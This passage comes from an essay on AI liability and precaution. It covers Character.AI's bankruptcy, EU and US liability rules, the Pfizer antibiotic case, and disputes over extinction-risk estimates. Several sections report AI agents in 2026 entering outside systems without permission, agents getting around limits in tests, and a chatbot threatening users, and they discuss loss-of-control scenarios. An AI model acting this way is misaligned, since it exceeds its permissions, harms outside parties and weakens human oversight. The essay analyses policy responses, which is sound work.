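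*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". The buyer in such a sale normally gets the business without its old debts, and people with claims against the company have to share the proceeds. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the app's buyer is a new company called Smirks and Pangs, and that Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the technology. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the Smirks and Pangs bid at more than $32 million by including non-cash payment.

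Much of Character.AI's value had already gone to other companies. Garcia's complaint describes a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Google in August 2024, two months before she sued, under which Google rehired the founders and several important employees. Before the bankruptcy, Disney had hired 66 of the remaining 86 staff, and it expects to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. The judge let the sale process go ahead but did not approve the releases from liability that Disney and the former staff had negotiated. State attorneys general have opposed the sales. *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026) reported on 3 December that they had asked the court to wait another week before considering the sales.

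Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay "judgment-proof". This affects behaviour long before any bankruptcy, because a company ignores damage it could never pay for. A rich company can also leave a risky product to a small one with little to lose. Garcia alleged that the founders had set up Character.AI partly to avoid Google's safety rules and protect its brand. Her claim that Google supplied a component mattered because Google could pay.

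A larger accident makes the gap much wider. Suppose an AI system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing $20 million a year would remove the risk. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so the safeguard is well worth buying. But a company worth $5 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $5 million a year and it will not buy the safeguard.

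Liability fails most completely in the case of extinction, because no court or claimants would remain. The owners would want to protect their own lives, but liability would add nothing to that motive. Liability works when an injury is limited, somebody survives to sue, and the company can pay, so it suits the harms that DAIR listed better than the ones the pause letter's signatories feared most.

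Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts extend liability to larger disasters by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident could easily have been much worse. If a court thought that one in 10,000 incidents like the Hugging Face break-in would turn into a disaster costing $100 billion, it would add $10 million to the damages for each incident, so the company would start paying for the disaster before it happened. American law makes this difficult, since the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. The court would also have to estimate the probability of disaster, which is the very number disputed by people who disagree about runaway AI.

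Compulsory insurance would help with accidents of intermediate size. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the operators' liability at roughly that total. An insurer that had to pay for AI accidents would inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. But insurers may not want the business. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes injuries from generative AI. Insurers lack a long record of claims to set prices from, and one faulty model could injure the users of many insured companies at once. If nobody will insure a product at a price its maker can afford, that may be a warning about the product, or it may only mean that the market for AI insurance is new.

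### Europe's new rules on proof

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive addresses the other weakness, the difficulty of proving cause. It replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly defines software, including AI, as a product, a question American judges still have to decide case by case. Governments had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products put on the market after that date.

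An injured person must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to show carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect in three situations:

- the company does not hand over the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

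If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes the causal link. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The second route will be limited for a while because the EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

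The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data files. Discrimination and loss of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves, so a European in Derek Mobley's position could not use the directive to sue over a biased hiring program. It therefore excludes many of the harms the critics care about most.

The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have covered claims based on fault, including some for discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had broken a duty of care, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement.

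Unless a country decides otherwise, manufacturers also escape liability under the Product Liability Directive if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence is fair to careful companies, but it removes much of the incentive for precaution where the science is least certain. A company has good reason to guard against harms already described in the literature, such as chatbots' influence on vulnerable users, but less reason to guard against harms that nobody yet knows how to detect.

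### American laws and bills

Bills in the US Senate would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers under federal law for defective design or failure to warn. It would also limit companies' use of contracts to escape responsibility, which bears on OpenAI's argument based on its terms. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some suits when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their AI to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish technical specifications and a model card, which describes how a model was tested and what its limits are. Margaret Mitchell and Gebru helped to invent model cards, and DAIR asked for similar disclosure, but the critics wanted developers to disclose this information and still be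 held accountable.

Since January 2026, defendants in California have been unable to escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. This rule is close to DAIR's view that responsibility lies with builders and not their machines. Another California law requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by a violation sue. Plaintiffs can point to that specific duty instead of having to persuade a court what reasonable care would have been.

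A 2025 Rhode Island bill would go further and make developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the AI. Contracts and warnings protect these people least, since they had no choice about the risk.

### What liability might discourage

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, has objected that strict liability could discourage AI that does far more good than harm. JURIST quotes his complaint that such liability rests on "a presumption that courts can know all they must". Courts see the injured person but not the people whom the same product helped. If a medical chatbot sends a hundred people to hospital in time and wrongly reassures one, its maker may have to compensate that person but receives nothing extra for helping the others.

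This objection is strongest for free products and for benefits that reach people who never pay. When customers do pay, the maker earns some money from the product's benefits and can raise the price to cover occasional injuries. Negligence is also an option, and it is a milder rule because a court can consider the expense of a safeguard and the benefits users would lose.

Open release raises a different problem. Some developers publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) for anyone to copy and adapt. They can't recall the copies or see how people use them, and may earn nothing from them. Eric Goldman's blog argues that the reasoning in *Garcia* could make a model's developer strictly liable for other companies' products, and so push developers towards keeping their models private. Universities and small companies that depend on free models would lose most.

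Europe's directive partly meets this concern by exempting free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product becomes responsible for the software's defects. Conway also wrote that Garcia would not have shown that Google supplied a component if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. Garcia's claim survived because she alleged that Google had contributed the model itself and helped to put it into the app. This reasoning gives less protection to a developer that publishes a complete model than to one that publishes only its methods, because the model could be the defective part.

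## How much evidence should trigger action

A government that wants to prevent an injury has to decide sooner, and on weaker evidence, than a court that awards damages, because the court can wait for the injury and then ask for proof of what caused it. A European Union policy document and an EU court case about animal feed set out how weak the government's evidence may be.

### The European standard

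The *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out the European Commission's rules for using the principle. Officials may use the principle once they have identified a possible danger to health or the environment and had scientists evaluate the danger as completely as they can. The evaluation must give "reasonable grounds for concern", but it need not establish cause and effect or quantify the probability of harm. Officials should also consider the views of a scientific minority if its members are credible. How much risk society will accept is a political question, and the decision may be to do nothing.

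The European Commission said that precautionary measures must be proportionate, consistent with measures in similar fields, and not aimed at zero risk. It said regulators should compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, and review measures as the science develops. The Commission accepted that the law could make producers of drugs or pesticides prove safety before sale, but refused to make this a general rule. Groups calling for zero-trust AI governance wanted something much closer to a general rule for AI.

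The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, applied these ideas in a case that Pfizer brought over virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals in small doses to make them grow faster. Doctors treated people with related drugs, and Danish officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to humans, so Denmark banned the additive. In July 1998 the EU's scientific committee examined the Danish data and found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. A week later the Danes submitted a new study on live rats, which the committee said added nothing new. The EU's governments still banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed that December.

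Pfizer, the world's only producer of the additive virginiamycin, lost its challenge to a ban on it in September 2002. The judges held that a ban may not rest on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified" (quoted in Segnana's *The Precautionary Principle*, 2002), but that governments need not wait for the harm to appear. Three studies suggested a link between the additive and antibiotic resistance in people, and the judges gave weight to the near impossibility of reversing resistance. They upheld the ban even though Danish doctors had not yet begun to use the related drugs.

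The governments could overrule their scientific committee because they, unlike the scientists, answer to voters, but their reasons had to be of at least the same scientific quality as the committee's. The judges also upheld the ban on a second antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, on which the committee had never given an opinion. According to the press release in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), officials already knew enough about other drugs in the same class to ban it. San Francisco's supervisors reasoned similarly when they inferred the effects of face matching in their city from tests and trials elsewhere.

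Under the *Pfizer* standard, conjecture alone does not justify action, however terrible the feared event. When the evidence goes beyond conjecture, governments have wide discretion and may give extra weight to grave or permanent harm. The error-cost formula sets no minimum level of evidence, so a large enough disaster can justify a restriction at almost any probability. The *Pfizer* judges asked only whether the governments had made an obvious error, and they ruled that the ban was allowed, not that it was required.

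These rules come from health and environmental law. Vargas and De Gregorio argue in *The Transformation of Risk Regulation* that the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act, have moved away from them. Nobody can test for lost privacy or unfairness the way a laboratory tests a feed additive, so these laws judge risks by their effect on fundamental rights and leave much of the assessment to companies. *Pfizer* therefore doesn't settle what the EU may do about chatbots, but it is still a useful standard because the judges weren't thinking about either side of the AI debate.

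### Three claims about AI

The claim that face matching makes more mistakes with some groups than with others easily meets the standard. NIST, which has no commercial stake in the technology, measured the differences. Wrongful arrests are also documented, so restrictions are now mostly prevention of known harm rather than precaution.

San Francisco's supervisors had less evidence in May 2019. The best-known audit had tested whether software could tell women from men, and a supplier could have objected, as Pfizer did, that the studies did not answer the question. But the supervisors also knew of the false alerts in London, so their concern was more than conjecture. A total ban would be harder to defend as proportionate if a lighter rule, such as Virginia's limit on arrest warrants, protected people equally well. Brian Hofer's fear of perfect surveillance doesn't fit the standard neatly, because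 it is a prediction about what police would do with accurate software, and no accuracy test can confirm or refute it.

The evidence that chatbots harm minors is weaker, although the harm is more serious. The lawsuits describe several deaths, but a list of deaths can't show that chatbots raise the risk of suicide. Roughly one in 10,000 older American teenagers dies by suicide each year, so among a million users of that age, about 100 would die by suicide in a year even if the app had no effect. To find out whether chatbots raise the risk, researchers would have to compare users with similar teenagers who don't use them, or study the conversations, which the companies hold.

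The fear that chatbots contribute to suicides is much more than conjecture. How a chatbot could do harm is easy to understand, some families have transcripts, and death is irreversible. This should be enough to justify requiring chatbots to respond properly when a user mentions suicide, since little would be lost if the fear turned out to be wrong. Closing chatbots to everyone under 18 would need better evidence, because many teenagers may benefit from them. Officials could also start with research or a public warning, both of which the European Commission counts as precautionary measures.

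Loss of control over advanced AI has no recorded victims. The antibiotic virginiamycin had no known victims in Denmark either, but the governments had some scientific support for each step by which its use in animal feed could harm patients.

| Step | Antibiotics in feed, 1998 | Loss of control, start of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hazard appears | Bacteria in animals become resistant: observed | AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend: observed in tests |
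| It spreads | Resistance passes to people: several studies, extent unknown | Systems get around limits on what they may do: observed in tests |
| Nobody can undo it | Resistance is almost irreversible: accepted by the court | People cannot regain control: no example |
| Grave harm follows | Infections that drugs no longer cure: known from other antibiotics | Mass death or permanent loss of power: no example |

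On a strict reading of *Pfizer*, extinction is still conjecture, because the last two steps rest on argument alone. The fear that AI systems will get around their limits isn't conjecture, so a government could require developers to test for this behaviour and contain it. A long halt to AI development would need evidence for the later steps.

People who fear extinction could reply that officials should listen to credible scientists, and that many AI researchers share the fear, as the 2024 survey Scott Alexander cited shows. The researchers' support makes the view respectable, but the *Pfizer* judges wanted to know what data an opinion was based on as well as who held it.

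### Whether extinction has a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can justify a probability that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes by similar drivers, but AI has never caused an extinction. Astronomers can estimate how often a huge asteroid will hit because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the size grows. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI.

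That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12 per cent or more. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38 per cent. Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others.

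A good forecasting record doesn't show whose estimate to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster would score higher. The number is so high partly because the two answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, a rough calculation gives about 100,000, which is still far too many to be practical.

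These critics also suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under the scoring rule, forecasters face an unlimited penalty for giving a probability of zero to something that then happens, but almost no penalty for saying 1 per cent when the true probability is one in a million.

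These critics conclude that whoever wants a restriction must justify the risk estimate behind it, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons. They would not restrict AI development on the strength of these figures, and instead want policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against precise figures, and it matters because the figures have little effect on decisions once the stakes are high enough. By the error-cost formula, estimates of 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent lead to different decisions only if a missed catastrophe is between 32 and 262 times as bad as a mistaken restriction. Many people would put extinction far above that range, so either estimate would justify almost any restriction. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is a good reason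 to believe in God.

But the lack of a reliable probability doesn't show that a restriction is wrong. The European Commission explicitly rejected the lack of a numerical estimate as a reason for inaction. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger of extinction, and no past cases support that forecast either.

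The philosopher David Thorstad, whose blog was one source for the distraction argument, disputes an assumption behind the fear rather than the numbers. Many accounts of runaway AI assume that a machine able to improve itself would do so ever faster. In "Against the singularity hypothesis" he replies that research usually gets harder as it advances. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is good evidence against a sudden leap, but it is weaker if machines can do the research themselves, since the supply of researchers might then grow very quickly. It also doesn't rule out losing control of many systems no cleverer than people.

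### The case for a lower threshold

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, as the European Commission did in 2000. They combine it with the right to life, which in their view requires governments to protect people from threats, even uncertain ones.

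Druzin and colleagues set a very low threshold for evidence. They accept that scientists disagree about the probability of extinction and rely on a general agreement that it is "non-zero". Nearly every imaginable disaster has a probability above zero, so this would not have satisfied the *Pfizer* judges. Expert concern is a better basis, and they cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. But "could" is compatible with a very small chance. Even if a precautionary duty exists, a government might claim to meet it by paying for research.

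The International AI Safety Report, which nearly 100 experts wrote for governments in 2025 under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called the question of when to act an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance in AI may leave them no time to protect anyone.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, propose reducing the dilemma by distinguishing rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a rule of the first kind and a nutrition label requirement is one of the second. Limited evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require something like a label immediately, because such rules produce evidence.

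They list 15 measures of this kind, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. As of February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of them. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

These critics think it is risky to wait for evidence to accumulate by itself, because the evidence that emerges is biased. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Legal advisers warn company staff against writing dangers down, since a victim's lawyer may later find the document. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many have taken money from the companies concerned. A clean safety record can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger had flown safely nine times before it exploded.

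This argument helps critics of present-day harms as much as it helps people who fear extinction. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser, who called rules on AI discrimination a solution in search of a problem because there had been no "massive evidence" of it. Someone who requires that much evidence can dismiss concerns about biased hiring tools as well as concerns about runaway AI.

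European judges have come close to endorsing this part of their case. In a later ruling on pesticides, they held that precaution obliges lawmakers to ensure that authorities receive enough information to assess the risk. The ruling may have had little practical effect, since *Fact or Fiction*, an article on the case, argues that the judges did not seriously apply this test to the rules before them.

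Casper and colleagues are too optimistic about the burden and results of reporting rules. They call the burden of registering an advanced model "practically negligible", which is fair for a large company filling in a form. But Canada's questionnaires and New York's hiring audits show how little a government learns when nobody checks the paperwork. Reporting rules also help least when a disaster is the first clear sign of danger.

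Tobacco companies once made the same demand for more evidence. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and later broke with the company, wrote that such a demand "is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 people who wrote a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article did not disclose.

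The history of tobacco is a good reason to ask who gains from a delay, but it doesn't show that the evidence for any particular fear is strong. By 1965 doctors had followed tens of thousands of smokers, and there is no comparable evidence on loss of control of AI. Several AI executives also warn of that catastrophe themselves, unlike the tobacco executives of the time. The comparison fits better when an AI company asks a bereaved family to prove what caused a death while the company holds the records of the chatbot conversations.

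### What the 2026 incidents change

In 2026 AI companies disclosed that their agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had entered outside systems without permission. The best known case was the Hugging Face break-in. These incidents were the first widely reported cases in which behaviour that researchers had seen in tests harmed someone outside the laboratory.

Critics of present-day AI harms treat these harms as already documented and caused by people. Lina Khan wants enforcers to pursue the executives responsible, and Timnit Gebru regards the products as faulty and unreliable. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute distinguishes real safety problems from claims about extinction. On this reading, responding to the harms doesn't require a precautionary principle, because existing law and better supervision would be enough.

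Researchers who worry about catastrophe see the incidents as an early stage of what they fear. Amodei, for example, warned that a similar swarm might take over the internet. People on this side deserve credit for predicting that agents would get around their limits. But how far the break-ins should change anyone's mind depends on whether other views predicted them too, and a careless company with badly supervised software would also cause break-ins.

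If the break-ins were twice as likely in a world where runaway AI is a real danger as in one where it is not, an AI expert who began at 3 per cent should move to about 6 per cent, and a superforecaster who began at 0.38 per cent should move to about 0.8 per cent. Both would be more worried, but the expert's estimate would still be seven to eight times the superforecaster's.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main arguments predate the break-ins but support another reading of them. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they called a risk speculative when nobody knows whether it is above zero and further observation could settle the question. They put catastrophic loss of control in this group. They preferred ordinary defences, such as limiting what an AI system can reach, monitoring it and making likely targets more secure. The break-ins strengthen the case for all of these defences but don't show how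 likely extinction is.

In terms of their asteroid example, break-ins resemble small impacts. A long record of break-ins would show how often agents escape and how much damage they do. To forecast extinction from that record, we would also need to know how the frequency of escapes changes with their size. Amodei assumes in his warning that the size will grow quickly as the systems improve. That is plausible, but nobody has a rule for it as reliable as the one for asteroids.

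The second step in the table now has support from outside the laboratory, which is enough under the *Pfizer* standard to justify outside monitoring and strict limits on what agents can reach during tests. Such rules would be consistent with those for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, which have to prevent a leak before one has happened. The third step still has no example. People did regain control after the break-ins, which is mildly reassuring about today's systems but less so about more capable ones.

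A government that wanted to rely on these incidents in court would also need someone independent to examine them. The *Pfizer* judges asked for scientific advice that was excellent, independent and transparent, and a company's account of its own failure is not independent, even if it is candid.

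## One principle or two: the cases compared

People who fear catastrophe and people who dismiss it can both support close monitoring of AI agents after the 2026 break-ins, so agreement on a measure doesn't show that they share a principle. The critics have rarely stated a principle, and Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly work that systematically develops the position opposed to worry about existential risk. Any principle therefore has to be inferred from the critics' demands, which the table lists for each case.

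In the last column, the people before the slash bear the consequences of a false alarm, and those after it bear the consequences of a missed harm. The table includes the pause letter for comparison.

| Case | Harm feared | Evidence required | Burden of proof | Remedy | Who bears the errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAIR statement | Exploited workers, synthetic media, concentrated power | Harm already happening | No proof before release; builders answer for outputs | Disclosure, labels, worker protection | Companies / workers, artists, the public |
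| "Stochastic Parrots" paper | Emissions, bias, misleading text | Results from earlier models | Developers must document their data | Collect only what they can document | Users of models nobody builds / marginalised groups |
| Critics' forecasts | Bias, leaks, scams, election fakes | Resemblance to measured harms | Mostly none in law | Further study; a ban on deceiving voters | Honest campaigners / people the fakes target |
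| Environmental justice | Pollution of poor and Black areas | Less than proof if the harm is grave | On the polluter | Permits, clean-up, a say in decisions | Companies, workers / neighbours |
| Facial recognition halts | Wrongful arrest, mass surveillance | Tests and abuses elsewhere | On police, under a moratorium | Ban or moratorium | Victims of unsolved crimes / people wrongly arrested |
| Impact assessments | Unfair decisions | None against the particular system | Agency must look for harm, not prove safety | Study, publication, sometimes approval | Staff, through lost time / people the system judges |
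| Zero-trust framework | Present and foreseeable harms | None against the particular product | Company must prove it "not harmful" | Approval before release; some bans | People a delayed product would help / users and bystanders |
| Existing law | Discrimination, unfair practices | Actual or likely injury, or a statistical gap | On the accuser first | Orders, halts, damages | Firms, honest customers / applicants, shoppers |
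| Liability | Injury and death | An injury, in court | Mostly on the victim | Damages | Users of withdrawn products / victims, if the company can't pay |
| Reporting rules | Any harm from AI | Limited evidence | Developers must supply information | Registration, audits, incident reports | Developers / the public |
| Pause letter | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control | General research | Developers must show safety beyond reasonable doubt | Six-month halt, then regulation | People waiting for AI's benefits / everyone |

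The critics differ from one another as much as from the letter's signatories. Liability law usually requires a victim to prove harm, while the zero-trust framework would require a company to disprove it.

### The same principle with a higher threshold

The philosopher Neil Manson showed how one principle can lead to very different policies. Turner and Hartzell (2004) report in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that he found the same three parts in every formulation: a feared harm, a required level of knowledge and a remedy. Changing any part therefore gives a new formulation.

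In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel treats different precautionary rules as "versions" of a single principle. One version bans an activity if it might cause irreversible harm. Another requires some scientific evidence of the harm, and even then calls only for replacing the activity with an alternative where that is feasible. He says a precaution should be as strict as the severity and plausibility of the threat warrant. On his account, the pause letter and San Francisco's ban could be two versions of one principle.

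Opponents can also share Stephen Gardiner's rule for avoiding the worst outcome while disagreeing about whether its four conditions hold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sees the climate debate this way. In the AI debate, Gebru disputes one condition by denying that runaway AI is a realistic outcome. Anyone who expects AI to cure diseases disputes another, that people care little about the gains they would give up.

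But accepting Gardiner's rule commits a person to little. Steel objects that its conditions make the decision easy, because they describe a precaution that requires little sacrifice and is sure to prevent a disaster. Many rules that conflict in other cases all support taking that precaution, and Gardiner's rule gives little guidance once the precaution requires a large sacrifice.

The error-cost formula does give guidance there. Under it, a regulator should restrict something when the probability of harm, p, exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a missed harm. With invented inputs, the formula produces both camps' policies.

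| Decision | Who decides | p | M ÷ F | Threshold | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop police face matching | Either camp | 40% | 4 | 20% | Stop it |
| Halt training of larger models | A critic | 0.01% | 999 | 0.1% | Continue |
| Halt training of larger models | A signatory of the letter | 3% | 999 | 0.1% | Halt |

The critic and the signatory use the same threshold for the halt and disagree only about p. That threshold is far lower than the one for face matching, because the formula requires less evidence as the harm gets worse. A critic who demands recorded victims before acting against extinction is therefore adding a minimum level of evidence to the formula, one that applies whatever the stakes. The *Pfizer* judges also set such a minimum when they ruled out conjecture.

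Without such a minimum, a missed harm 999,999 times as bad as a false alarm lowers the threshold to one in a million. If the loss is unlimited, the threshold falls towards zero, and any possible disaster, however unlikely, justifies a halt. Manson called this the "catastrophe principle" and raised an objection familiar from Pascal's wager. A person who believes in God to avoid hell may find that God punishes people who believe for that reason. Likewise, a precaution against catastrophe might cause one, for example if a halt left the least careful developers to continue alone.

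The formula can take this into account. Suppose a needless halt has a probability q of causing an equally great disaster. F then grows with M, and for a very large M the threshold settles near q / (1 + q) instead of zero. If q is 1 per cent, the threshold is about 1 per cent. The median AI expert's estimate in the 2022 forecasting tournament, 3 per cent, would then justify a halt, but the median superforecaster's, 0.38 per cent, would not. This threshold depends on q, which is as hard to estimate as p.

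Steel points out that requiring a minimum level of evidence doesn't remove the problem either, because the evidence for a precaution's side effects may meet that minimum too. Critics who would ban police face matching on fair evidence of wrongful arrests must also consider any equally good evidence that it prevents murders.

The minimum evidence can also be set too high. Turner and Hartzell note that the more evidence a principle requires before something counts as a threat, the less useful it is under scientific uncertainty, the situation it was meant for. A critic who counts only documented harm as a threat has given up precaution.

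Some direct evidence suggests that the dispute is partly about thresholds. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, traces one dispute to disagreements over standards of evidence, which risks to prioritize, and whether precaution is premature or overdue. Five speakers argued that climate change, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and wars involving AI were more credible dangers than an AI takeover. They were willing to worry about catastrophes but wanted better evidence of this one. Five speakers are too few to represent a camp.

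The two camps also give the same reason for putting the burden of proof on developers. Druzin and colleagues, who fear extinction, cite Judge Weeramantry's dissent in New Zealand's 1995 case over French nuclear tests. He argued that the party causing a threat may hold most of the information about it. Druzin and colleagues would keep AI products off the market until developers fully understood the possible harm, a stricter rule than most critics have proposed. Bender and Gebru's demand for documented data and AI Now's demand for independent testing respond to the same lack of information.

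Reproducing both camps' policies with one formula doesn't show that either camp uses it. Gardiner's rule applies only when nobody can estimate p with confidence, and *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* reads both his principle and Steel's as sometimes conflicting with standard cost-benefit analysis. *There is no core to precaution* rejects the search for a single formula. It compares Gardiner's rule with a handful of practices from navigation and argues that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. The table gives that argument some support, because the zero-trust framework is stricter than a facial recognition ban about who must prove what but would allow far more products.

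### A rival principle

The critics seem to have a principle of their own, because better evidence of runaway AI might not persuade DAIR to support a pause, and a perfectly accurate face-matching system would not satisfy Brian Hofer. The two principles may differ on who is responsible, whose losses count and what a remedy is for.

DAIR insists that responsibility for harm lies with the builders, not their machines. The usual formulations of the precautionary principle are vague about who is responsible. Turner and Hartzell complain that the Wingspread participants said measures "should be taken" but not who must take them or pay for them. They consider assigning the duty to whoever does the risky activity or contributes to it, but then can't tell whether a shopper who buys the product is contributing. DAIR's clearer answer fills this gap without contradicting the principle. The pause letter's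 signatories also gave the main duties to developers, and even an agent that escapes control has a company that trained it.

A deeper difference is whose losses count, because the formula adds up losses regardless of who suffers them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to this kind of addition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks it also matters whether people accepted a risk or had it imposed on them.

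Suppose a program that checks benefit claims saves 100,000 taxpayers $10 each and wrongly cuts off 20 claimants, who lose $20,000 each. The taxpayers gain $1 million and the claimants lose $400,000, so simple addition favours the program. A rule that protects the worst-off people first would reject it. So would a formula that counts the claimants' losses three times. But no fixed weight would give the same result as the rule in every case, so the two differ in principle.

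Even so, the catastrophe camp could adopt the rule too. The political theorist Catriona McKinnon defends precaution against climate catastrophe with two ideas from John Rawls: that treating people as equals means making the worst-off group as well off as possible, and that justice extends to later generations. If runaway AI is plausible, the worst-off people may be those who live through it. Whittaker looks at people who are already in danger, such as low-wage workers and disabled people. The two camps could therefore agree to put the worst-off first but disagree about who they are.

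The critics' concern with power is harder to fit into a precautionary principle. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes harm to a person, a group and society. A biased face-matching system harms the person it misidentifies, and it harms people of colour as a group when such cases add up. It also damages everyone's shared interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

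Evidence about accuracy cannot answer an objection to power, such as AI Now's objection to OpenAI. An objection to power that doesn't depend on uncertainty is a view about who should govern, not a form of precaution. Hofer's objection does involve uncertainty, since nobody knew whether San Francisco's police would misuse an accurate system. He can argue that the city should therefore not give them one, which is an ordinary precautionary argument, though the harm is unusual.

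The critics also don't apply these ideas consistently. DAIR and the 1991 environmental justice delegates wanted affected people to take part in decisions, but the zero-trust groups gave them no role in approving products. Lawyers who bring disparate-impact cases rely on a standard that Congress wrote for every large employer, regardless of what software it uses.

### Prevention under another name

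If the critics act only on known harms, they want prevention. Governments ordinarily restrict people's freedom to protect others when the victims have not chosen the risk, the harm is severe and probable, and the restriction is proportionate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers see a precautionary principle as extending this rule to harms of unknown size or probability. Stopping Rite Aid's false alerts or a hiring program with a written age limit requires no such extension, because the cause was plain. Detroit's limits on face matching also followed arrests with a known cause.

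Prevention is a poor description of the cases in which critics or their allies acted, or wanted to act, before anyone had documented the harm:

- San Francisco banned police use of face matching a year before the press reported the first wrongful arrest of an American based on a match.
- Bender and colleagues' limit on data would stop a developer before anyone had trained a model on it.
- AI Now wanted agencies to assess systems that nobody had complained about.
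- The zero-trust groups would withhold approval from a product with no known victims.
- The FTC acted against Rytr without showing that anyone had published a false review.

A defender of the prevention answer could say that the harm was already known for that type of system, just as an inspector can condemn a kind of wiring that has caused fires elsewhere without waiting for one in the building. But this works only if the resemblance is reliable, and the critics' analogies were more reliable on bias than on elections. Acting on an inference that can fail in this way is acting under uncertainty, so it is precaution, though a cautious kind.

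Waiting for documented harm also misses injuries that nobody records. Smuha writes that victims may not challenge an injury because they don't know an opaque system has wronged them, or because it is too small to be worth the expense of a lawsuit. She would borrow a right to information, a right to take part in public decisions and access to the courts from environmental law. None of these would require proof of individual harm.

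Prevention and compensation belong in a precautionary system. The first requirement in the European Environment Agency's *Protecting early warners and late victims* is laws that detect and address risks before they cause harm, supported by other legal tools. The critics' proposals include both kinds of measure. Their lawsuits seek prevention and compensation, while their proposals for assessment and approval are precautionary.

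### What the two camps can share

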